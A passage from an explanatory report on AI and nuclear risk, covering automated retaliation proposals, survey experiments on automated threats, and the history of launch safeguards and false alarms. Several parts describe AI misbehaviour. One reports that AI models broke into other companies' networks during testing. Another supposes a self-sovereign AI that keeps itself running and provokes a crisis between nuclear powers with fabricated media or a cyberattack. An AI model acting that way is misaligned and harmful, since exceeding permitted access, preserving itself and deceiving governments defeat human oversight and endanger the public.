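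Schneider and colleagues found that a weak network gave leaders no immediate incentive to fire first, contrary to what many scholars had expected. Players behaved most riskily when they had an "exploit", a way into the enemy's network, which made them overconfident and encouraged counterforce campaigns and nuclear alerts. Weaknesses in a team's own network were a secondary danger, because they led players to predelegate or automate launch authority. If the researchers divided the teams evenly, each condition had only about 29 teams, too few for precise comparisons.

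This finding also suggests that when one country tracks another's submarines and mobile missiles, the tracking country's overconfidence may be more dangerous than the other country's fear, which is the usual focus of the argument about these weapons. However, the players were not heads of state, and they were reacting to cyber capabilities, not AI. The game is evidence of what people might do with access to an enemy's network, but it doesn't show how likely AI is to provide that access.

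Before the current generation of AI, Lindsay stressed the difficulty of gaining covert control of a nuclear command network in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, and warned that an attempt could cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis. AI may reduce the skill and time an attacker needs. Biddle reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during routine internal tests in 2026.

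In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then disclosed a more fundamental discovery. While testing its unreleased models, each company had found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography used online. The flaws had been there from the start, but it took AI to find them. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards.

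The statement reports no link to nuclear systems. An American launch order also has to match codes that crews keep in safes, and breaking internet encryption would not reveal those codes. An attacker could more plausibly read or alter information in less protected systems that leaders use during a crisis.

The design of a network also affects what an intruder can achieve. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability Networked Instability* argues that a network built around a few central nodes is efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. Networks that are complicated or entangle different systems make unintended escalation more likely. An AI system that combined all of a country's warning data into one assessment could become a central node, even if it were not connected to the weapons.

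### AI outside human control, and new weapons

Panda also considers a catalytic war in which the third party is a "self-sovereign" AI, one that would earn money to pay for its own computing and keep running without human help. If two nuclear powers were competing to regulate AI and their efforts threatened the computers it ran on, a crisis between them might be useful to it, even if causing a war was not its goal. It could provoke that crisis with fabricated media or a cyberattack that seemed to come from one of the two powers.

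Panda presents this as a possibility for theorists to consider, and no known AI has done anything close to it. The break-ins during testing suggest that AI systems can pursue a task in ways their developers did not intend. Surviving independently and manipulating two governments would be much harder than those break-ins. But keeping humans in charge of launch would offer limited protection against a system that works by misleading them.

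Some researchers expect AI to threaten humanity more directly. Biddle quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 10 per cent. Biddle objects that accounts of how this would happen are vague, and thinks the incident with the Chinese ship deserved more attention.

AI could also make it easier to design weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. Several states developed biological weapons without AI, but they needed teams of specialists. An AI that supplied some of this expertise would let smaller groups try, though they would still have to produce and deliver the weapon. A weapon that a small group could afford might escape the budget scrutiny that reassured Kahn, and neither nuclear safeguards nor launch rules would apply to it. Vermeer's team at RAND considered engineered diseases a more plausible route to extinction than nuclear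 war.

Maas and colleagues were less worried about swarms of small armed drones. They cited an estimate that an attack with $100 drones could kill or injure 100,000 people for about $40 million, less than the price of one American Minuteman III missile with its warheads. But they doubted that anyone could soon build enough drones to kill a million people across several regions, their threshold for a global catastrophe. They relied partly on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. Drone purchases for the war in Ukraine have far exceeded that forecast, so their conclusion is now less secure.

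### How AI could lower the risk

AI could also give leaders more reliable information and more time to use it. In Blair's timeline, the president may already be deliberating when the radars confirm an attack. If software could reliably separate real missiles from false readings using satellite data alone, the president might have a firm assessment by minute five. Officers could also dismiss more false alarms before they reached the president. These gains depend on the software being right about events it has rarely or never encountered.

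Tracking launchers can reassure countries as well as frighten them. The superpowers began using satellites to check arms control agreements in the 1970s, and AI could search many more images for undeclared launchers. An inspector needs a reasonably accurate count, while an attacker needs to know where nearly every launcher is at once. A system that found 45 of 50 launchers could therefore expose large-scale cheating and still leave five for retaliation. But the country being watched cannot easily tell how good the system is or what its owner plans to do with it.

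AI can help defenders find and repair weaknesses in networks. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding them early gives defenders time to act, and they plan to move their own systems to the new cryptographic standards by the first half of 2027. Maas and colleagues thought it unclear whether AI would strengthen defence as much as attack. Lin's *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* adds more modest benefits, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

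Uncertainty about new technology may also make leaders more cautious. Schneider and colleagues cite case studies, experiments and war games that found little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. Leaders have a reason not to rely on a cyberattack if they do not know whether it would work or what defences the enemy has. AI could weaken this restraint if it made attackers more certain of success.

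Better warning mainly protects a country against its own mistakes. Even with excellent warning software, the United States would still be in danger from a false alarm in Russia, given the shortage of working satellites that Podvig described. AI might help Russian officers interpret their radar data, but it could not supply the missing satellite observations.

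## The argument for automating retaliation, and whether it would work

A few specialists want AI to do more than improve warnings. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both have long experience in the Pentagon's nuclear organisation, suggested in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) that the United States might need an AI-based system able to order nuclear retaliation by itself. They worry that a president could run out of time to retaliate. The economist Thomas Schelling studied a different problem, that an enemy may not believe a president would carry out a nuclear threat. Automation might help with either problem, but a system that solves one may not help with the other.

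### Shrinking warning time

Lowther and McGiffin think new weapons could leave the president less time than ballistic missiles do. They quote a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile, which can fly at five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact. They also worry about stealthy cruise missiles, which are slower but fly low along winding routes to avoid radar. One Russian company sells a cruise missile launcher that looks like a shipping container. Such weapons might destroy parts of the American command network before the president had made a decision.

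Lowther and McGiffin set out four possible responses and admitted that each has serious drawbacks.

| Option | What the United States would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger second strike | Put missiles on roads and railways so that more of them survive | Many Americans, possibly including the leaders, die before the country responds |
| Pre-emption | Strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent | It is "antithetical to American values" |
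| Equal danger | Station missiles near rivals so that they too have only minutes, then negotiate | One country that refuses to negotiate could set off a race for first-strike weapons |
| AI-based command | Let AI detect an attack and order a response the president approved earlier | AI often fails, and there are no past nuclear wars to learn from |

AI is appealing because it seems to preserve prompt retaliation, which each of the other options would replace or supplement with something unpleasant. But Lowther and McGiffin did not show that AI was the best choice. They thought it might relieve the time pressure "to a small degree", called it "no panacea", and wrote that the choice among the options was not their primary concern. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summarised their solution as giving AI control over the launch button. This fairly describes the fourth option, but it makes their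 recommendation sound firmer than it was.

Five years later, China was rapidly expanding its arsenal, Russia had invaded Ukraine and North Korea was building more weapons. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) concluded that the case for the system had grown stronger, and explained how it might work.

### Manual and automatic modes

Soon after taking office, the president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each, which the system would store. In manual mode, software would process warning data faster than the present system does and show the president the stored response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect the incoming weapons and authorise the best-fitting response itself. During a nuclear crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic mode and tell the adversary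 about the switch.

To prevent mistakes, several algorithms of different designs would perform each AI task, and the system would act on their assessment only if they all agreed. Otherwise a person would have to step in. This would reduce false alarms, but it would also cause delays in real attacks. Suppose there are three algorithms, each misses 1 in 100 real attacks, and their errors are unrelated. All three would then detect

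0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = about 97 per cent of attacks.

In the other 3 per cent, the system would nearly always have to wait for a person, even though it is meant to respond when people don't have time to. Adding more algorithms would make such delays more common. Algorithms that use data from the same satellite can also all make the same mistake.

Lowther and McGiffin say their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide, because the president chooses the responses. In 2019, though, they described AI that would "decide which response is appropriate" from a list of approved options. The president would set the policy in advance, but software would judge whether an attack was happening and what kind it was, which is the judgement that matters in a false alarm.

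If a stored response were large enough, the system in automatic mode would be a doomsday device in the strict sense, even if missile crews still turned their keys.

The proposed system would also act earlier than Perimeter, which waits for nuclear explosions and dead communication links. Lowther and McGiffin think Perimeter gave Soviet leaders the confidence to ride out a first strike. The automatic mode they propose would respond to incoming weapons, so it could launch on a false alarm that would not trigger Perimeter. A president could presumably store an instruction to wait for explosions, but then the system's speed would matter much less.

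Manual mode is easier to defend. Lowther and McGiffin point out that the president does not take part in the nuclear command system's regular exercises and would face the decision without practice. Working through possible attacks in peacetime could help, but it requires only advisers and some of the president's time.

### Whether faster missiles call for faster decisions

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, wrote the most detailed reply, *Whither Skynet?* (2019). He denied that Russia's new weapons had changed the strategic balance. Russia's Avangard, a glide vehicle that manoeuvres through the atmosphere, is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower over a long flight, so it gives leaders more time. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo also known as Status-6, could destroy a port but could not reach the headquarters of Strategic Command in Nebraska,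 and probably could not get close enough to Washington to kill the leadership. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast threaten the capital, but they already did during the Cold War. O'Brien thinks Russia wants the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, a purpose Vladimir Putin has stated openly.

His reply works better against Avangard than against a hypersonic cruise missile that lands within six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin wrote in 2019 that such missiles were still in development. Even if short warning is becoming a bigger problem, it is unclear how much AI could help. A system that responds to incoming weapons cannot respond to a stealthy missile that no sensor has detected. If sensors do detect it, faster software can save only the time people would have spent on the same task. In Blair's timeline for an American launch, the warning teams need about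 three minutes to assess the first satellite signal, while contacting, briefing and waiting for the president takes about thirteen. Automatic mode would therefore save time mostly by removing the period in which a president might notice a mistake.

Speed also matters less if retaliation can wait. O'Brien points out that some American missile submarines are always at sea, and that the United States has cheaper ways to make sure somebody can give them orders. It could build more mobile command posts and backup communications, write letters of last resort as Britain does, or restore the ability to refuel the president's aircraft in flight. Lowther and McGiffin object to relying on a second strike because so many Americans would die in the first. But automatic retaliation would not save those people either, unless it deterred the attack or destroyed weapons the enemy had not yet launched.

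O'Brien doubted that software could understand a nuclear crisis. AI had by then mastered the board game Go, in which both players can see every stone. In a crisis, an enemy would flood American sensors with misleading data, and in a war it would attack the sensors and the networks that carry their data. AI now handles ambiguous information much better than it did in 2019, which weakens this objection, except where the sensors are lost.

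He still thought AI could help people decide. In 1962, American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. During the crisis, American military leaders planned to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing what the photographs implied. Software that matched the photographs in time might have helped them learn that the warheads were already there.

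Most specialists oppose letting AI launch nuclear weapons without human involvement. One speaker in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* argued for using AI in almost every part of nuclear command, but not for automated authority to release weapons with no human on the loop. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argued in 2021 that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, also wanted a human to make every decision to use a nuclear weapon.

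### Making a ruinous threat believable

Even a president with plenty of time and working communications might choose not to retaliate. Retaliating would not bring back the dead, and it could provoke the enemy to use its remaining weapons. An enemy who expects the president to reason this way may not take the threat of retaliation seriously.

Schelling thought that such doubts were much stronger when a country promised to fight for somebody else. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, begins by observing that the United States hardly needed to tell the Soviet Union it would fight if attacked, but had to work hard to convince the Soviets that it would fight for its allies. Schelling wrote that the difficulty was to demonstrate that "we would have to" fight. The French president Charles de Gaulle questioned whether the United States would "trade New York for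 Paris".

A state can make its threat to retaliate more credible by making the response hard to avoid. During the Cold War, the United States stationed troops in Western Europe, in the path of a Soviet invasion. *Credible Commitments* calls these troops a "trip-wire", because Washington could hardly have stayed out of the war after thousands of Americans had died. This made the response "nearly automatic" without any machine. In 1959, before Perimeter existed, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened that if the West sent in tanks, "Our rockets will fly automatically", according to an account by Schelling quoted on the website Athenarium.

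Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it, because then only the other driver can prevent a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine is trying to do the same thing.

A threat can also work if the person making it keeps some control. Schelling imagined two mountain climbers tied together. One climber cannot believably threaten to jump, because both would die, but can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. The other may give in to reduce the risk. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960).

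A simple rule shows why a small risk might be enough. A country has reason to give in if

(chance of war if it refuses − chance of war if it gives in) × cost of war > cost of giving in.

Suppose a country would lose 10 units by giving in to a threat and 1,000 units in a war. It should give in if refusing would raise the chance of war by more than 1 percentage point. The threat can therefore succeed even if everyone thinks it will probably not be carried out.

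Whether the threat deters an enemy also depends on how likely war is if the enemy complies. If the machine fires only when the enemy crosses a line, the enemy has a reason to stay behind it. That reason is weaker if the machine might also fire by mistake, because the enemy could then be attacked even if it complied. If war were equally likely either way, the enemy would gain nothing by complying.

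In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling saw some value in seeming unreliable, noting that "sometimes we can get a little credit for not having everything quite under control". He also pointed out that a threat cannot work on somebody who does not hear or understand it. A launch machine is an extreme case. An enemy's threats cannot stop it from launching, which may make the threat of retaliation believable, but for the same reason no appeal can stop it from launching by mistake.

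The machine would also remove a safeguard that Schelling thought essential, the human decision to go to war. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He thought an accident could lead to war only by prompting somebody to decide on it, so governments should try to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents. With an automatic trigger, an accident could start a war without anyone deciding to fight.

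The danger grows if both countries automate retaliation. Suppose Russia had activated Perimeter in a crisis and the United States had put Lowther and McGiffin's system in automatic mode. A false alarm could cause the American system to launch, and nuclear explosions would follow in Russia. If they also cut the links to the General Staff, Perimeter's conditions would be met, and only the crew in its bunker could prevent a Russian launch.

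Schelling's reasoning supports Lowther and McGiffin less than it might seem to. They want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States itself, which is where he thought the American threat was most credible. Automation would add more credibility to a threat that people have good reason to doubt, such as a threat to use nuclear weapons in support of an invasion.

### Secrecy and the off switch

The logic of commitment never favours secrecy, because a secret retaliation system carries all the risk of a public one and deters nobody. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel unseen can no longer turn the car and has given the other driver no reason to swerve. Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 plan follows this logic, since the president would tell the adversary about the switch to automatic mode.

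The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it probably wanted the system mainly to reassure its own leaders. Lowther and McGiffin believe it also influenced the United States, which they say learned of the system and signalled that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. They give no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with a former CIA director's astonishment when he heard about the system in 2009.

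A country might still gain something by keeping others unsure whether a known machine is switched on. Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at the University of Pennsylvania, compare this with the American policy of not saying whether it would defend Taiwan. Uncertainty might frighten a rival while doing the leader less political harm than announcing that a computer controls nuclear weapons. This works only if the rival knows that the machine might exist.

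An off switch creates a different problem. In Lowther and McGiffin's design, the president could return the system to manual mode, so an adversary might gamble that the president would lose courage and do so. The machine in *Dr. Strangelove* avoids this weakness because nobody can turn it off. Removing the switch makes the threat more believable but takes away the last chance to stop a false alarm from causing a war. Kahn rejected his own machine partly for this reason.

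### Three experiments on automated threats

Nobody has publicly used an automated launch system to coerce another country, so there are no historical cases that show whether it would work. In *Delegating Destruction*, published in *International Organization*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain, two with the public and one with Members of Parliament (MPs). An earlier version, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), describes parts of the experiments that the published article moves to an appendix.

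The scenario takes place in 2030, five years after the end of the war in Ukraine. Russia, still led by Putin, invades Estonia, a member of NATO. Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. The researchers wrote three versions of his threat:

- **Ambiguous:** Putin issues the warning and says nothing about nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit:** Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO has crossed the line. Putin keeps control of the decision.
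- **Explicit and automated:** Russia makes the same nuclear threat, but AI will launch the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the launch system is on.

Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and how likely it was to use one by mistake if NATO did not. They also said whether they would support Britain joining NATO in missile or air strikes. Schwartz and Horowitz define the threat's credibility as the estimated chance of deliberate use, and its effectiveness as people's willingness to back down.

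The scenario is a demanding test, because many scholars think nuclear threats fail when a country uses them to gain territory. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would persuade India to accept the result, but India fought back. The test is also demanding because Britain has nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to help defend Estonia. However, Russia's large arsenal and history of nuclear threats may have made the scenario easier to believe.

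In the first survey, in September 2023, 800 British adults read the ambiguous threat and answered the questions. The researchers then gave each person one of the two explicit threats, chosen at random, and asked again. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 per cent after the ambiguous threat to 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Explicit threats also made people more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons, so Russia might gain in the crisis but face a stronger Britain later.

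People who read the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than people who read the explicit threat under Putin's control, and the chance of accidental use over 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of the first group strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the second. But between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it, perhaps because they felt bound to defend Estonia or thought Russia was bluffing. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or opposition to disarmament.

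The wording of this survey may have exaggerated the effect. The automated version stated that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision, although a real system might include an override. The researchers removed that sentence and its counterpart in the other version, then surveyed about 1,060 adults in February 2024. Automation again made the threat more credible. People were also less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, but this difference was no longer statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance.

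In October 2024, the polling company YouGov surveyed 117 MPs using the softer wording. Because the sample was small, each MP read all three versions, with the two explicit threats in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under Putin's control in each survey.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
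| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The main figures are the same in the published article and the earlier version. The 9-point difference among MPs looks slightly less certain in the published article, where chance alone would produce such a result about 2 times in 100 rather than 1 in 100. Nine per cent of 117 MPs is only about ten people.

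No effect of automation was significant in all three surveys. The public consistently found automated threats more credible, but only the 2023 survey clearly showed that this made them less willing to cross the line. MPs were less willing to cross it even though they did not find the automated threat more credible.

### Why MPs backed down without believing the threat more

The result for MPs is odd because, in theory, automation works by making a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. MPs may have given similar best guesses for both threats but felt less sure about the automated one, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and so backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would more readily forgive them for giving in to an unprecedented machine than to an ordinary threat.

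The experiment did not test either explanation. If MPs mainly wanted an excuse, automation could help an aggressor even when the target's leaders think it does not change the danger, and it would help most when those leaders already wanted to back down.

In the public's 2023 answers, automation increased the perceived risk of crossing the line by about 12 points, but increased the perceived risk of an accident by slightly more. By the rule for giving in, people therefore had no more reason to back down than before, because backing down would not protect them from the extra danger. Similarly, in the MPs' estimates, crossing the line added about 12 points to the risk when Putin kept control (38.5 minus 26.3) and about 11 when he did not (39.1 minus 28.2).

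Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might itself encourage a country to back down. That makes sense if giving in would end the crisis sooner and persuade Russia to turn the system off, but not if Russia would leave it on to protect what it had seized. The survey did not ask respondents which outcome they expected, and some may have recoiled from the more frightening scenario without comparing the risks.

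### The temptation to automate, and the problem of proof

The experiments suggest that a leader might have a reason to automate nuclear weapons for attack as well as defence. In their August essay *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warned that a country losing a conventional war might automate its nuclear forces to frighten its enemies into stopping. A country might also do so because it feared a strike on its leadership, or because AI had made conventional war so fast that it feared a sudden defeat. But Schwartz and Horowitz expect most leaders to decide that the risks are too great.

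They call the effects "meaningful but modest". The essay gives the increase in credibility among the public as over 13 points, apparently from the 2024 survey, since the article reports 12.3 for 2023. Many participants did not change their minds.

The evidence that leaders would be tempted to automate retaliation is also indirect, because the experiments measured how people respond to an automated threat, not whether a leader would want to make one. A leader might never learn of these effects, or might care more about keeping personal control. A survey also cannot show what leaders would do in a real crisis, when they would have secret intelligence, advisers, allies to consult and millions of lives at stake. Most MPs would not make the decision, and other countries might react differently from Britain.

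The experiments may differ most from reality in that participants were assured the machine was on. In a real crisis, a rival would have to work out for itself whether it was. Schwartz and Horowitz think that would be extremely difficult, because no country is likely to share the program's source code and let an enemy look for weaknesses. A leader could also demonstrate a machine and then secretly leave it off. If automated threats work, leaders have a reason to bluff, so others have grounds to doubt them.

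By a rough calculation, this doubt could shrink the 12.3-point increase in credibility to about 4 points if people believed there was a one in three chance that the machine was on, and otherwise treated the threat as an ordinary one under Putin's control. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat does not need to be certain to work, and the rule for giving in supports them. A leader who is losing a war, or who is known to distrust the military, might also find it easier to convince others that the machine is on. But a leader who could bluff successfully would have little reason to build the machine, because a bluff carries no risk of it firing by mistake.

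Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear powers make their second-strike forces more secure. Like O'Brien's cheaper measures, this would give a country that fears decapitation less reason to automate its retaliation. It would do less to discourage a country that wanted to use automation to seize territory, because that country would be trying to frighten its opponents rather than survive their attack. For that case, Schwartz and Horowitz want NATO to rehearse its response in war games before anyone makes such a threat.

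## Whether nuclear safeguards have held in practice

Militaries rely on locks, rules and officers to keep nuclear weapons under control. These safeguards have a long record, and much of the American part is now public in declassified memos, a Senate investigation and several audits. Computers and sensors in the warning system failed repeatedly, but people stopped every known false alarm before a launch. Tests and equipment meant to make the system more reliable caused some of those alarms, and at least twice an officer seems to have helped by departing from the rules.

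### Always and never

The two requirements of the always/never rule that Hays described conflict. A lock that stops a thief from using a warhead might also stop a crew that has a valid order but a broken radio. The Joint Chiefs of Staff raised this objection to tighter control of American weapons in Europe, arguing that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness".

Warning sensors involve a similar trade-off. Heat from other sources, in the atmosphere or on the ground, can register on satellites as a rocket engine. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the sensors had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, but not so sensitive that they overwhelmed staff with irrelevant readings. They called this balance "a continuing problem".

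### Locks, keys and screening

Minuteman missiles, which sit in underground silos, have a coded lock in their launch equipment, similar to the permissive action links that keep warheads inert. In an article by Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the missiles, an officer who manages the codes compared entering one to cocking a pistol. The crews then turn their keys to launch the missiles.

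The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or with the means to launch one. Each person must know the job well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule protects well against one disturbed or bribed officer, but less well against anything that affects both people at once. In 2008, three members of a Minuteman crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep in a rest area while holding classified launch code devices. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force removed all three from missile duty and punished six other officers, including two squadron commanders.

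The military also screens the people it gives nuclear duties. Supervisors and medical staff look for drug use, heavy drinking, illness and erratic behaviour and can suspend anyone whose reliability they doubt, but nobody screens the president in this way.

These measures restrict who can use a weapon. They do nothing to stop a valid order that rests on a false warning.

### How the locks arrived

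By the early 1960s the United States had spread nuclear weapons across NATO bases in Europe. President Kennedy wondered whether American control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted further deployments until there were plans to install locks. American officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon, or that somebody might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

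Engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, showed Congress a prototype of the permissive action link in the spring of 1961. They had called it a "proscribed action link", but military leaders thought a word meaning "forbidden" would put officers off, so "proscribed" was changed to "permissive", according to doc.surf's *Permissive action link*.

On 6 June 1962, Kennedy signed the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), an order that committed the government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American forces, but not for weapons elsewhere. Fourteen months later, officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding on locks for the missiles in American silos, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

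Minuteman missiles eventually got a coded lock, but Blair (2015), a former launch officer, wrote that the crews knew the code. Until 1977, he said, they had to set a panel in their control centre to 00000000 before the missiles would respond to their keys. If he was right, the lock would not have stopped a crew that wanted to launch without an order. The only remaining safeguards would have been the two-person rule and the need for a second vote.

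The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the launch code for Minuteman nuclear missiles had ever been eight zeros. The Pentagon answered that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Neither side has settled the matter. Blair had worked with the equipment and described a particular panel. The Air Force had the records, but its denial does not explain what the panels were set to instead. The denial also depends on the word "used", since Blair was describing what a crew would have had to enter before a wartime launch, which has never happened. The documents cast doubt on news reports that dated the zeros from 1962, which is too early if officials had not yet decided on Minuteman locks in August 1963. Blair's own statement gives no starting date.

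### Authority given in advance

A code lock does not restrain a commander who has the code. Blair wrote in 1993 that the American military already held every code needed to order an all-out strike, although many people believed it had to get essential codes from the president first.

Some commanders also had permission to use nuclear weapons without contacting the president. Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions in the late 1950s that let senior officers do so if an attack left no time to reach him or had cut him off. Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not contact the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy still left the arrangement in place, as did Lyndon Johnson. Until Johnson changed the instructions in 1968, they provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared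 during an attack, even a conventional or accidental one.

Blair called predelegation America's version of the doomsday machine, "with less technical gadgetry". He said it applied when commanders had lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions are almost the same. Predelegation falls short of a doomsday device because an officer still has to decide whether to launch, as Perimeter's bunker crew does, but a single explosion in Washington could meet both of Blair's conditions.

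Predelegation also weakens the claim that only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The public believed this for about thirty years while secret instructions allowed others to order their use. In 1993 Blair presumed that the instructions were still in force and urged the president to revoke them. He later said that Washington had rolled back the practice when the Cold War ended.

### How a warning reaches the president

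The safeguard against a false warning is confirmation by separate sensors, usually satellites and radars. It has existed in some form for most of the nuclear age, but not at the start. In October 1960, a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, which officers soon recognised as false.

By 1979 the United States had three levels of response to signs of a missile attack. Duty officers at four command posts held a "missile display conference" to discuss an odd reading. If the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on the continent, thought a threat was possible, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference" and precautions began, such as readying aircraft. A "missile attack conference" would bring in the president.

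Hart and Goldwater found that between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147, about two a week, to discuss readings that might have indicated a threat to North America. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, but no alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference.

| Alarm | What failed | What exposed the mistake | Time taken | Procedure |
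|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979, US | A radar took a falling rocket body for a missile | No second radar saw it, and the predicted impact time was passing | A few minutes | Duty officer departed from it |
| 9 November 1979, US | Test data appeared on live screens | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Six to eight minutes | Staff followed it in assessing the warning |
| 3 June 1980, US | A chip corrupted routine messages | Sensors showed nothing, and the screens disagreed | Minutes | Staff followed it |
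| 26 September 1983, USSR | Satellites took sunlight on clouds for missiles | An officer's judgement, then silence from the radars | Several minutes | Officer probably departed from it |
| 25 January 1995, Russia | Radar crews took a research rocket for a possible missile | The rocket's course | No official timing | Staff apparently followed it |

### The alarms of 1979

William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the phone during the October alarm. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the Pentagon had called at four in the morning. One of three west coast radars had reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom found it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered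 how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

The rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to start a higher-level call that included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. He considered it but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the expected time of impact was passing. Odom pointed out that the call would have given the president only "uncertain data on which no confident decision could have been made". The officer's name is not in the memo, and his decision is far less well known than Petrov's four years later.

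Five weeks later, on 9 November, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack with more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened. Popular accounts instead blame someone who loaded a training tape by mistake.

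Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the response in a memo to President Carter, which is attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They rejected the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a time of eight minutes, measured from when the test data appeared to when NORAD assessed that no attack was under way.

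Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had already taken off, though the president was not aboard. Brown thought the staff had handled the warning properly but admitted to mistakes, and he ordered a review of the procedures for launching these aircraft.

Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces also reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing within two weeks of the event and had access to the records, so his account is probably more accurate.

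Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that during one of these alarms Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dated the calls to 9 November 1979, but that date is now in doubt. The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m., which fits the hour better, and was caused by a fault that produced numbers full of 2s, which would fit the figure of 2,200.

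### The faulty chip of 1980

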